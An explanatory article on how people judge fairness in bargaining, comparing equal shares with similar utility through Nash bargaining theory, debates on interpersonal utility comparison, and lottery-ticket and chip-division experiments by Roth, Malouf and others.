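# Equal shares or similar utility: how people judge fairness in negotiation

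## What equal shares and similar utility mean

Fairness in negotiation concerns how parties who gain by agreeing ought to divide that gain. Economists, psychologists and game theorists (who study choices whose results depend on what several people do) have examined it mostly through small bargains, such as splitting a sum of money, sharing out a box of goods or settling a price. Their work uses two ideas of equality. Under equal shares, each side gets the same quantity of whatever they divide, regardless of what it is worth to them. Under similar utility, both sides end up about equally well off, even if one gets a larger quantity. Utility is the economist's term for a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one party.

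Equal shares and similar utility often lead to the same deal. If two friends find a twenty-dollar note and take ten dollars each, their shares are equal and, for most purposes, so are their benefits. But suppose two heirs split a set of tools equally, and one is a carpenter while the other will leave the tools in the garage. The carpenter benefits much more from an equal share.

Both ideas concern the outcome of a negotiation, but people may call other parts of it unfair too. Albin (1992), in *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, separated four types of fairness. Structural fairness covers the conditions in place when the talks begin, such as who takes part and which issues are on the agenda. Process fairness covers how the parties behave, including whether each gets a hearing and whether anyone bluffs or deceives. Procedural fairness covers the mechanism that produces the deal, such as a coin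 toss, or having one child cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Outcome fairness covers the principle behind the final division and whether the parties still think the agreement fair after living with it. The types interact. A party that thinks the structure is biased against it will probably not regard the result as fair, and parties who face a burden that nobody can divide may accept an unfair result because a fair procedure produced it. Equality is one of several principles of outcome fairness, alongside need and reward in proportion to contribution. Albin notes a basic difficulty with equality, which is that someone has to decide what the parties should have equal amounts of.

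### The bargaining problem

The standard way of stating such questions comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. For Nash, a bargaining problem consists of the feasible deals, which are all the agreements the two could make, and the disagreement payoff, which is what each receives if they make none. A deal needs both people's consent, so either can cause disagreement by refusing. Nash also assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, which real negotiators seldom are.

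Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes how a researcher builds such a model. The researcher lists the possible agreements and the outcome of disagreement, then determines how much each party values each one. The model keeps only these utilities, plotted as points on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. Two negotiations with the same graph count as the same problem, even if the goods are different. One criticism of this simplification is that a theory that keeps only utilities cannot express equal shares, which is a statement about quantities of goods. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, made the general point that such a theory must ignore some substantive features of the things people bargain over.

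A deal is efficient, or Pareto efficient, if no other feasible deal helps one side without hurting the other. Most theorists want a rule to choose efficient deals because they think rational people would not settle for one deal when another would be better for both.

Suppose Ana and Ben have four books and four lamps to divide, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Ana scores a book at 20 points and a lamp at 5. Ben scores a book at 15 and a lamp at 10. Each person's score for a bundle is the sum of the scores for its items, so the whole collection is worth 100 points to each of them. Both prefer books, but Ben's preference is milder. The last three columns of the table repeat the sums with Ben's scores cut in half.

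| Deal | Ana | Ben | Total | Product | Ben, halved | New total | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything to each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 25 | 75 | 1,250 |
| Two books to Ana, the rest to Ben | 40 | 70 | 110 | 2,800 | 35 | 75 | 1,400 |
| Three books to Ana, the rest to Ben | 60 | 55 | 115 | 3,300 | 27.5 | 87.5 | 1,650 |
| All books to Ana, all lamps to Ben | 80 | 40 | 120 | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 1,600 |

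Giving each person half of everything is the simplest form of equal shares, but it is not efficient. If Ana trades her two lamps for one of Ben's books, she goes from 50 points to 60 and he goes from 50 to 55. Giving Ana all the books and Ben all the lamps raises the total further, but Ana then gets 80 points and Ben gets 40. That deal also gives each of them four objects, so even equal shares requires deciding what to count.

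### Rules for choosing a deal

Seven rules cover most of the range from equal shares to similar utility. In the formulas, x is a side's payoff from the deal and d is its disagreement payoff.

- Equal shares: each side gets the same quantity of every kind of item.
- Equal money: each side's share has the same cash value.
- Equal gains: both sides gain the same amount over their disagreement payoffs, and as much as that condition allows. Here x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂.
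- Maximin: the worse-off side does as well as possible.
- Nash solution: the product of the two gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), is as large as possible.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky solution: the deal is efficient and gives each side the same fraction of its own greatest possible gain. A side's greatest possible gain is the most it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff.
- Greatest total: the sum x₁ + x₂ is as large as possible.

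The equal-gains and maximin rules are similar, but Roth and Malouf explain that they differ when exact equality would waste something. Equal gains still requires equality in that case, while maximin allows inequality to avoid the waste. For example, the only way to hand out all eight items and give Ana and Ben exactly equal scores is to give each of them half of everything, for 50 each. Under maximin, it is better to give Ana three books, because the worse-off side then has 55.

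The Nash solution is that same deal, because 60 times 55 is larger than the product of the scores in any other deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side an equal fraction of its maximum, picks it too. Both maximums are 100, so equal fractions mean equal scores, and no efficient deal in whole items is closer to equal than 60 and 55. Because whole items limit the possible splits, the theory usually lets the parties agree on a lottery between deals. With lotteries, the rules no longer all choose the same outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, maximin and equal-gains rules would each give Ana and Ben about 57 expected points apiece, while the Nash rule would give Ana an expected 67 and Ben 50, which is less equal but has a larger total.

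Nash started from conditions that a solution should meet and showed that only the product rule meets them. The chosen deal should be efficient. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the payoffs should be equal. Changing the scale of one side's utility should not change the deal. Nor should removing deals that the parties would not have chosen. Theorists have argued most about this last condition. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with the condition, roughly, that new opportunities should not harm a side if they leave the other side's best possible payoff unchanged. Only Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule meets the revised set of conditions. Nash meant his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do, but Kıbrıs points out that one can also read any of these rules as advice an arbitrator might give.

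### When one side has less at stake

If Ben's scores are cut in half, a book is worth 7.5 to him and a lamp 5. Half of everything then gives Ana 50 and Ben 25. The maximin deal shifts in Ben's favour: Ana keeps only two books and he gets the rest, which gives her 40 and him 35. The greatest total becomes a poor guide for anyone who cares about Ben. Because he and Ana now score a lamp the same, every deal that gives Ana all the books adds up to 100, including the one that gives her everything.

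The Nash solution still gives Ana three books (60 for Ana and 27.5 for Ben), because halving Ben's scores halves every product in the table and doesn't change their order. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice also stays the same, because Ben's best possible score has fallen from 100 to 50 and 27.5 is still 55 percent of it.

Under a property theorists call scale invariance, multiplying one party's utility numbers by a constant leaves the chosen deal unchanged. Kıbrıs illustrates it with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, where the candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. With payoffs on the same scale, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all pick a tariff of one half. If the Union's payoffs double, the first two rules still pick one half, but the equal-gains rule raises the tariff to two thirds, which is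 worse for the Union. There is a case for this increase if the payoffs are in euros, because the Union then really does have more to gain. But if the payoffs only represent the Union's preferences, doubling them changes nothing in the world, so there is no reason to change the tariff. Kıbrıs makes the same point in a footnote, noting that the equal-gains rule treats the parties' payoffs as comparable, and so as more than representations of preference.

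With any additive scores, including those in the example, half of every kind of item is worth exactly half of the whole collection to anyone, whatever their tastes. A normalised score runs from 0 for no deal to 100 for the party's best possible deal, so half of everything always gives both sides 50. Ben gets 50 whether his raw scores for the collection add up to 50, 100 or a million.

With additive scores, therefore, equal shares is a form of similar utility, and the two standards differ in only two situations. In the first, the raw stakes differ and someone objects that Ben's half is worth 25 while Ana's is worth 50. In the second, tastes differ in a way that lets a trade raise both sides above 50, and the improved deal no longer contains equal quantities. An experiment that includes neither situation cannot show which standard its participants hold. This argument depends on additivity.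 If a third and fourth lamp are worth less to Ben than the first two, half the lamps give him more than half their value, and an even split can leave the normalised scores unequal.

### Comparing utility between people

Whether Ben's 25 can be meaningfully compared with Ana's 50 depends on where the numbers come from. Economists usually derive them from choices between gambles, using a procedure that Roth and Malouf describe. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. On this reading, Ana's 60 for three books means that she is indifferent between having them and taking a 60 percent chance of getting the whole collection.

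The 0 and the 1 are conventions, however. Nash observed that if a function u describes someone's choices, so does au + b for any positive a. Halving all of Ben's scores, for example, doesn't change his choices. In Nash's example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The difference between these gains has no meaning in the theory, since Nash told his readers to regard the two utility functions as arbitrary.

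Doubts about comparing different people's utility are much older than bargaining theory. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. In 1932, Lionel Robbins wrote, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, cites Robbins for what was still the orthodox view in economics.

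Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Anyone deciding which friend should have it will ask who would enjoy it most, which means comparing their utilities. Harsanyi granted that such judgements are often wrong, especially between people of very different backgrounds, but argued that this does not make them meaningless. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, so someone who knew enough psychology could estimate how well off another person would be in a given position. He allowed that the method might fail for esoteric art.

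Harsanyi also distinguished comparisons of levels (Ana is better off than Ben) from comparisons of differences (Ana gains more from this book than Ben loses). The greatest-total rule requires only comparisons of differences, while maximin, in the form that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, requires comparisons of levels. So a person can reject one of these rules because they doubt that the comparison it requires can be made, and still accept the other.

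List's position lies between the sceptics and Harsanyi. Observed behaviour is consistent with many ways of matching one person's utility scale to another's, so evidence alone cannot settle a comparison. He thinks translation between languages has the same problem, but people can still translate because conventions settle what the evidence leaves open. A fixed link between utility and something observable could do the same for comparisons of well-being.

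The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that no "outside thing" was available for both people to measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes that two people's utilities share a unit if there is some commodity, real or abstract, of which t extra units always add t to each person's utility. Money would qualify if an extra dollar added the same amount of utility however much a person already had. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the numbers match what anyone feels. More than one unit may also qualify, in which case different units can favour different outcomes.

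The fairness rules a planner can use depend on whether utility can be compared between people. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers households that export electricity and sometimes have to cut back. If a unit of utility counts the same for every household, the planner can weigh average utility against inequality. If the planner can't tell whether one household values a kilowatt of export more than another does, they can't use such rules and need extra information, such as a reference point for each household.

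A common way to deal with this difficulty is to rescale everyone's utilities to the same range. Relative utilitarianism, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) summarises it, scales each person's utility from 0 to 1 and then looks for the greatest total. But the choice of scale is itself a judgement about fairness. If Ben's scores are low because he hardly cares about books or lamps, normalising them gives his mild wishes the same weight as Ana's strong ones. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that using a common range is the only way to compare preferences, and that it is unfair. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes that it is the only way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* contains an argument for equalising the variance of people's utilities instead of their range.

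Some standards don't require comparing one person's scores with another's. Albin mentions absence of envy, which makes a division fair if neither side would rather have the other's share. Each person applies only his or her own scores, so halving Ben's makes no difference. The deal that gives Ana three books passes, but the one that gives her all the books fails because Ben scores her books at 60 and his own lamps at 40. He would envy her even if one book were removed from her share. A proof in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (2024) connects this standard to the Nash solution. When three or more people each give the whole collection the same total score, the Nash product is the only rule, among those that add up some function of each person's utility, that guarantees that removing a single item from the envied share ends the envy.

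Two people can count dollars and agree on the count. Nash noted that utility is often roughly proportional to money over small amounts, and that his solution gives both bargainers the same money profit when money is the common measure. But equal money need not be equal benefit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) remark that most people would agree that a rich person can give up $100 more easily than a poor one. List calls comparisons of income unproblematic, though he adds that income may not be what matters morally.

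Early bargaining experiments assumed that each person's utility equalled the money they received, according to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides. Game theorists were unpersuaded, because Nash's theory represents every difference between individuals through their utilities, and the experiments assumed that those differences didn't exist.

Points that an experimenter assigns have a similar effect. A participant who reads that a lamp is worth 10 points to her and 5 to the other side can compare the two values directly. If the points convert into cash at a known rate, they are effectively money. Otherwise, only the experimenter's instructions make one side's point equal to the other's. Still, people readily act on such numbers when they can see them. Roth and Malouf describe an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs of students divided poker chips that were worth twice as much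 to one side. The students split the cash equally, which meant splitting the chips unequally.

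## Bargaining over chips and lottery tickets worth different amounts

Equal shares and similar utility lead to different deals when two people divide something that is worth more to one of them than to the other. Researchers ran a series of experiments with this setup in the 1970s and early 1980s, using poker chips and lottery tickets. The prizes were in cash, so participants who cared about equality could aim for either equal numbers of items or equal amounts of money.

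### Sixty poker chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974) recruited 60 male undergraduates for *Two-Person Bargaining* and seated them in pairs across a table. Each man received a dollar for taking part and could earn more only by reaching an agreement with his partner. Ten pairs divided another dollar. Ten others did the same under a rule that one player could take no more than 60 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, which the experimenter would buy back at 2 cents each from one player and 1 cent each from the other. Both players heard both prices.

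All thirty pairs divided the money equally. With the chips, the player who got 2 cents per chip took 20 and his partner took 40, so each earned 40 cents.

The experimenters had predicted 30 chips each, following the Nash solution. If the player with the 2-cent chips takes n chips, the gains are 2n cents and 60 − n cents. Their product, 2n(60 − n), is largest when n is 30. That split pays one player 60 cents and the other 30, for a product of 1,800, while 40 cents each gives 1,600. Because the Nash solution is scale-invariant, it would still be 30 chips each if one player's chips were worth a hundred dollars apiece.

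The participants therefore violated scale invariance. The chip game is the dollar game with the payoffs rescaled. Multiplying one player's cents by 1.2 and the other's by 0.6 turns every division of the dollar into a division of the chips, so 50 cents each in the dollar game becomes 60 cents and 30 cents in the chip game. As Roth and Malouf point out, the same prediction follows from any efficient, scale-invariant rule that treats the two sides alike, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails here too. It also fails in the game with the 60-cent limit. One player there could get at most a dollar and the other at most 60 cents, and equal fractions of those maximums would be 62.5 and 37.5 cents. All ten pairs ignored the limit and took 50 cents each.

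Nash's theory is about utility, not cents, and it predicts that a bargainer who dislikes risk does worse. A cautious player with 2-cent chips might well end up with fewer than 30 chips. But for caution to explain these results, the player with the 2-cent chips would have to be cautious in all ten pairs, and to exactly the degree that made the cash equal.

The results may have been unanimous partly because of the setting. Roth and Malouf suggest that social pressure probably matters more than money to people bargaining face to face over very small sums. The instructions also stated each player's price per chip twice, which made the cash values hard to overlook.

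### How lottery tickets make utility measurable

In 1979 Roth and Malouf got around the objection that cents are not utilities by having people bargain over chances of winning a prize.

1. The experimenter assigns each player a personal cash prize, for example $1.25 for one and $3.75 for the other.
2. The players bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning his or her own prize.
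3. If they agree, each enters a separate lottery. A player with 40 tickets has a 40 percent chance of the prize and a 60 percent chance of nothing. If time runs out before they agree, both get nothing.
4. Each player can therefore end up in only two positions, with the prize or without it. Because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the experimenter can set the utility of the prize at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0.
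5. On that scale, the utility of a 40 percent chance of the prize is 0.4. A player's share of the tickets is the player's utility.

The deal is already the kind of gamble that economists use to measure utility, so they do not need to find an equivalent one. A player's attitude to risk also does not matter. Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that risk aversion affects choices only when there are three or more possible outcomes, and these games have two. The method does assume that players care only about their own payoffs, which *Nash Bargaining* lists as a separate condition.

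Changing a prize from $1.25 to $3.75 only changes the unit of one player's utility scale. The Nash solution is therefore 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes. An equal split also gives both players a normalised score of 50, so they get similar utility in the only sense that Nash's theory allows. The rival standard is equal expected money, where a player's expected money is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it.

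Roth and Malouf's participants exchanged typed messages anonymously from separate computer terminals. Each played four games in random order against different opponents. In one group of eleven pairs, every player knew both prizes, while in another group of eight pairs, each player knew only their own. The gaps in the table are the first player's percentage of the tickets minus the second player's.

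| Prizes | Second player's limit | Gap if expected money is equal | Average gap, both prizes known | Average gap, own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes differed, a split of 75 tickets to 25 gave both players the same expected winnings, about 94 cents each. An even split gave one player expected winnings of about 63 cents and the other about $1.88. Players who knew only their own prize could not see this difference, and they divided the tickets almost evenly. Players who knew both prizes agreed on splits that were considerably closer to equal expected winnings.

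Roth reports that the agreements clustered at two points, equal tickets and equal expected money. Much of the apparent compromise in the average gap of 34.6 (a split of roughly 67 to 33) comes from averaging pairs that had settled on different standards.

### What people count when they cannot compare money

The even splits of 50 tickets each among players who knew only their own prize have two possible explanations. Perhaps people bargain in a scale-invariant way when they can't compare money, so Nash's theory is correct under those conditions. Or perhaps they count whatever they are dividing and give each side the same number.

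Roth and Malouf separated the two predictions in a new experiment, reported in 1982, in which players now divided chips that paid cash directly. In two of the four games there were 100 chips, so one more for one player meant one fewer for the other. In the other two, each chip that went to the second player used up two that the first could have had. The first player could get at most 150 chips and the second at most 75. A symmetric, scale-invariant rule would give each player half of their own maximum, or 75 and 37.5 chips, while players who only counted chips would take 50 each.

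Forty-six pairs took part, again anonymously and by computer, with twelve minutes for each game. They reached agreement in 177 of 184 games. When players knew only what their own chips were worth, the average gap in the two-for-one games was between 2 and 7 chips, far below the 37.5 that scale invariance requires. They aimed for equal numbers of chips, even though this gave one player a third of their maximum and the other two thirds of theirs.

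The results changed when both players knew that a chip paid 1 cent to the first player and 3 cents to the second. To earn equal money, the first player then needed 75 chips and the second 25 in the one-for-one games, or 90 and 30 in the two-for-one games. In the one-for-one games, the average gap between the players was 35 and 37 chips, compared with 50 for equal money. In the two-for-one games, it was 45 and 52, compared with 60, and seven of the twelve pairs in each game agreed on exactly 90 and 30.

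These pairs must have been aiming at equal money, because halving a round number would not give 90 and 30. However, the computer showed players the cash value of each proposal before they sent it. If they had needed to calculate it themselves, they might have split the money equally less often, or might not have thought of doing so.

Bargainers seem less inclined to divide money equally when they are anonymous. The one-for-one game without a limit on either player was similar to the poker-chip game, except that the players could not see each other. Its results were much more varied, which Roth and Malouf take as support for their view that the face-to-face setting produced the earlier unanimity. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The Houston pairs played once, with a value ratio of two to one, while the later players had four rounds and a ratio of three to one.

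### Exact equality or help for the worse-off side

In all the games described so far, the equal-gains and maximin rules lead to the same deal, because the players can gain equally without wasting anything. Roth and Malouf therefore added results from two lottery-ticket games in which the rules lead to different deals. In both games, each player received $10 for winning and $5 otherwise, but knew only his or her own prizes.

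In one game, the first player could have up to 60 percent of the tickets and the second up to 30 percent, with no further restriction. Exact equality would mean 30 percent each, leaving half of the first player's possible tickets unused. Under maximin, the first player takes all 60 percent, because this doesn't reduce the second player's share. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each.

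In the other game, the two players could share 90 percent of the tickets, but the second could have at most 40 percent. Maximin gives 50 and 40, and equality gives 40 each. Ten of the 19 pairs chose 50 and 40, one chose 40 each, four agreed on something else and four failed to agree. Few people, then, would reject a gain to the other player just to keep the payoffs equal. More pairs failed to agree in this game, perhaps because it was less obvious that the first player's extra 10 percent took nothing from the second. The second player could refuse to take all 40, and a few pairs did settle on splits such as 55 and 35.

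### Who has to know about the difference

When both players know both prizes, it is unclear whose knowledge matters. The player with the larger prize might feel uneasy about taking half the tickets, or the player with the smaller prize might object. Roth and Murnighan (1982) tried to separate these effects in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*. In every game, one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. An equal split of the tickets was worth an expected $10 to the first player and $2.50 to the second. If the first player got 20% of the tickets and the second got 80%, each could expect $4.

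The experimenters varied who knew both prizes: neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both. They also varied whether who knew what was common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Half of the pairs read shared instructions stating which player would learn what. The rest read only that the other player might or might not know both prizes.

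According to Roth's summary of the results, equal expected money influenced agreements only when the $5 player knew both prizes. In those conditions, agreements clustered around two divisions, one with equal tickets and one with 20% of the tickets for the $20 player and 80% for the $5 player. In the other conditions, they clustered only around equal tickets, even when the $20 player knew that an even split was worth four times as much to them as to the $5 player.

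The $20 players could have revealed their prize but usually refused, according to *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Crawford (2013). Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them eventually accepted half of the tickets. An even split therefore doesn't prove that both players thought it fair. Comparisons of money came from the players who would have gained from them, and those players needed to know the prizes to make them.

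Insisting on equal money also made negotiations fail more often. When the instructions did not reveal which players knew both prizes, *Nash Bargaining* gives failure rates of 8 percent when neither player knew both, 17 percent when only the $20 player did, 26 percent when both did, and 33 percent when only the $5 player did. Roth attributes the last figure to the difficulty of proving one's position. A $20 player who hears that the other prize is only $5 may honestly doubt it, and the $5 player cannot tell honest doubt from a bargaining ploy. The extra failures cancelled out the better terms, so in these conditions the $5 players who knew both prizes earned no more on average than those who did not.

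### Prizes stated in chips

One explanation of these results doesn't involve fairness. A player who knows both prizes can send messages that an uninformed player cannot, such as a complaint that the other player's prize is three times as large. These extra messages give the player more possible strategies, which may change the outcome. Roth was at first inclined toward this explanation.

Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1981), in *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining*, tested the idea by stating the prizes in chips. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the design. The players again divided lottery tickets, but each player's prize was a number of chips, each worth a set amount of cash. All players knew the number and cash value of the chips in their own prize. One group knew nothing about the opponent's prize, another knew the number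 of chips in it, and a third knew both the number and the cash value. The experimenters blocked messages that would have revealed the missing facts.

Players who knew only the number of chips in the other prize divided the tickets about evenly, like the pairs who knew nothing about the other prize. Players who knew the chip counts could make every argument about chips that earlier players had made about dollars, so if the available arguments were what mattered, the player with fewer chips should have received more of the tickets. The tickets shifted towards equal expected money only when players also knew the cash values.

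Part of the reason may be that the number of chips was a poor guide to anything a player might want. In two of the four games, the larger pile was worth less money than the smaller one, so it was sensible to ignore the count regardless of one's views on fairness. The strategic explanation still fails, because the possible moves and payoffs were equivalent to those in the earlier games with cash prizes.

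### Do people equalise the most meaningful quantity they can both see?

Crawford suggests that most of the agreements fit a ranking of norms, in which bargainers equalise money if their shared knowledge allows it, otherwise lottery tickets, and failing that, chips. This is one version of a natural reading of the whole series, that people look for the most meaningful quantity both sides can see and divide it equally.

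The reading gets the direction of every main result right. Pairs who could compare cash moved towards equal cash, while the other pairs split the tickets or chips evenly. It also explains why people gave each side the same number of chips in one experiment, where they were dividing chips, but disregarded the number in another, where they were dividing tickets and the chips only described the prizes. A simpler version of the ranking might be that people use money if they can and otherwise count the items they are dividing.

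But this reading predicts more agreement on equal expected money than actually occurred. When anonymous players knew both prizes, many still divided the tickets equally, although everyone could see that this made the expected money unequal. Players also disagreed more often when they had two standards to choose from. In Crawford's account, failures to agree were most common when the players knew enough to apply more than one norm, or when it was not public knowledge who knew what.

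The Roth and Schoumaker experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed ranking. One player could win $40 and the other $10, and both knew this. Each player demanded a percentage of the lottery tickets. If the demands added up to more than 100%, each player chose to repeat their demand or accept the other's offer. If both repeated their demands, they got nothing. Participants believed they were playing other people, but some faced a computer program for the first fifteen rounds. In one group, the program led players towards an 80 to 20 split in favour of the $10 player, which gave each player expected winnings of $8. In another, it led them towards an equal split of the tickets. A comparison group played other people throughout.

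In the last ten rounds, everyone played against real members of their own group, after seeing how each new opponent had behaved in five of the earlier rounds. When pairs agreed, the $40 players averaged 27 percent of the tickets in the group trained on equal money and almost exactly 50 percent in the group trained on equal tickets, a difference that persisted over the ten rounds. Both groups had the same prizes, rules and visible quantities, so visibility and meaning alone cannot have determined which standard people used. In the comparison group, the $40 players averaged 43 percent, closer to equal tickets than to equal money, even though every player could see the cash. Each group had only ten people, but the difference between the trained groups was large.

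Roth and Schoumaker conclude that bargainers' expectations of each other help determine the outcome. Crawford builds a similar idea into a model. If each side makes a final demand and both get nothing when the demands are incompatible, any division that uses up all the tickets can be stable. For example, if one player is certain to hold out for 70, the other does best to ask for the remaining 30, and the same reasoning applies to an equal split. The players need a way to converge on a single division, and a familiar idea of fairness provides it. Economists call a deal that stands out in this way a focal point. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives the equal split of a fixed sum as an example.

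On this view, a $5 player who considers half the tickets unfair may still be acting reasonably by accepting them, because holding out for equal money is risky when the other player denies having a larger prize. Crawford argues that players' deliberate withholding of information counts against the idea that they were simply trying to be fair. Fairness may still have mattered, however. Norms can coordinate strangers only if both sides recognise them, and the $5 players who complained evidently thought they were owed something. The experiments show that people recognise both equal money and equal tickets as standards. They don't show how many of the people who agreed to a split would have called it fair, because the experimenters recorded agreements without asking whether players thought them fair.

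### Small stakes, students and money as utility

The stakes were small. The Houston pairs bargained over 60 chips worth at most $1.20, and the largest prize in the later experiments was $40. Games that paid cash directly had to use small sums so that money could stand in for utility. But when the stakes are this low, a player loses little by being generous or by refusing a deal out of annoyance. People who share 80 cents equally with a stranger might therefore behave differently when bargaining over a year's salary.

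The participants were also a narrow group. Nydegger and Owen used male undergraduates at one urban university. Roth and Malouf recruited from an introductory business course for their 1982 study, and Roth and Schoumaker from undergraduate commerce classes at the University of Illinois. Everyone in these experiments knew how many chips or tickets there were to divide. Li, Prescott and colleagues describe a bias towards dividing a known total equally as a common laboratory finding, but outside the laboratory people often bargain without knowing the total.

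Treating money as utility is a smaller problem for the test of Nash's theory than it appears, because the lottery-ticket games avoid it and still show the shift towards equal money. Roth also describes experiments from 1985 that measured participants' attitudes to risk and then paired the more cautious with the less cautious. Caution affected the agreements as the theory predicts, but less than information about the prizes had in earlier games.

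Equal money is hard to interpret as similar utility here because the lottery method measures each player's utility on a separate scale. A player who asks for more tickets because the other player's prize is larger is comparing dollars across people, which those scales do not allow. A dollar probably does about as much good for one student as for another at the same university, so equal money is a fair stand-in for equal benefit between them, though it would be a worse one between a landlord and a tenant.

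Each game also involved only one kind of item, and both players always wanted more of it, so no one could trade something they valued little for something they valued more, as Ana does when she trades her lamps for one of Ben's books. The results therefore apply to bargaining over different stakes and may not hold when people also have different tastes.

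## What bargainers do when equality lowers the total

When goods are worth more to one side, splitting the money equally usually shrinks the total. The students who divided sixty poker chips so that each earned 40 cents made 80 cents together, but they could have made $1.20 if the student whose chips were worth more had taken all of them. Later researchers varied how much equality cost, which that experiment had not done, by letting pairs bargain freely over deals in which an equal split cost one or both sides money.

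### Choosing from a short list of deals

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, had 112 participants at the University of East Anglia each complete 22 short negotiations, changing partners between rounds. Each pair saw two or three possible deals, such as 50 points each, or 40 points for one person and 120 for the other. They had two minutes to chat and earned points only if both chose the same deal. Twenty points were worth £1, and the experimenters paid out three random rounds. The deals specified only payoffs, not goods, so an equal deal here means similar utility, with money standing in for utility.

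Half of the lists offered the unequal deal in both versions (40 and 120, and 120 and 40), so each person had a favourite. The other half offered only one version. The table gives the percentage of pairs that agreed on the equal deal. Most of the other pairs agreed on an unequal deal, and at most 14 percent failed to agree.

| Equal deal | Unequal deal | Is the equal deal efficient? | Chose equal, both versions listed | Chose equal, one version listed |
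|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 40 and 120 | Yes | 95% | 93% |
| 70 each | 40 and 120 | Yes | 83% | 91% |
| 60 each | 40 and 120 | Yes | 79% | 64% |
| 50 each | 40 and 120 | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| 40 each | 40 and 120 | No | 4% | 5% |
| 30 each | 40 and 120 | No | 7% | 0% |
| 50 each | 40 and 70 | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| 50 each | 40 and 240 | Yes | 36% | 30% |
| 50 each | 60 and 70 | No | 4% | 2% |
| 50 each | 60 and 120 | No | 4% | 5% |
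| 50 each | 60 and 240 | No | 9% | 0% |

Pairs almost never kept an equal deal that was inefficient. Only about one pair in twenty chose 40 points each over a split of 40 and 120, which would have given one person 80 more points without taking any from the other.

Support for efficient equal deals fell gradually as the unequal alternative offered more gain for each point given up. For example, moving from 50 points each to 40 and 120 takes 10 points from one person and gives the other 70, or seven points gained for each point given up. Galeotti and colleagues call this the gain-sacrifice ratio. More than 90 percent of pairs stayed with the equal deal at ratios below 2, a little over 60 percent at ratios of 2 and 3, and about 30 percent at ratios of 7 and 19.

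Standard theory doesn't predict such a gradual decline if bargainers care only about their own money. When both unequal versions are available, the Nash solution is the equal split at 70 each, because 70 times 70 is more than 40 times 120, but not at 60 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the equal split even at 50 each. The actual pairs' choices fell between these two predictions, as one would expect if some people care a lot about equality, some about the total and some about neither.

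The sacrifices were small, though, because ten points were worth only 50 pence, and only if that round was selected for payment. Participants also switched between favoured and unfavoured positions, so someone who gave way in one round might benefit in another. Two assistants coded the chats and found that participants mentioned earlier or later rounds in 24 percent of negotiations where the choice was between 50 points each and a single unequal deal of 40 and 120, compared with 6 percent of all negotiations. Some of the apparent concern for the total may therefore have been a loose form of turn-taking.

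Many pairs also found a way to get the larger total without giving up equality entirely. When the list included both versions of the unequal deal, they often played rock-paper-scissors in the chat, typing their moves at an agreed second, and the winner took the larger share. Almost everyone honoured the result, although nothing bound them to. With deals of 40 and 120, the game gave each player an equal chance at the larger share and an expected 80 points, compared with 50 in the equal deal. About 47 percent of the unequal agreements on these lists came about this way, so a count of unequal agreements overstates how many people were content with less than their partner. Pairs with only one unequal deal on the list hardly ever played the game, yet 59 percent of them chose 40 and 120 over 50 each.

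### The compromise effect

In eight of the table's eleven rows, pairs chose the equal deal more often when both unequal versions were available than when only one was. When the equal deal gave 60 each, for example, 79 percent of pairs chose it if they could also choose either 40 and 120 or 120 and 40, but only 64 percent did if one of those was missing. Over all the lists, the figures were 40 and 35 percent. The overall difference is modest, and most of the single comparisons would be weak evidence on their own.

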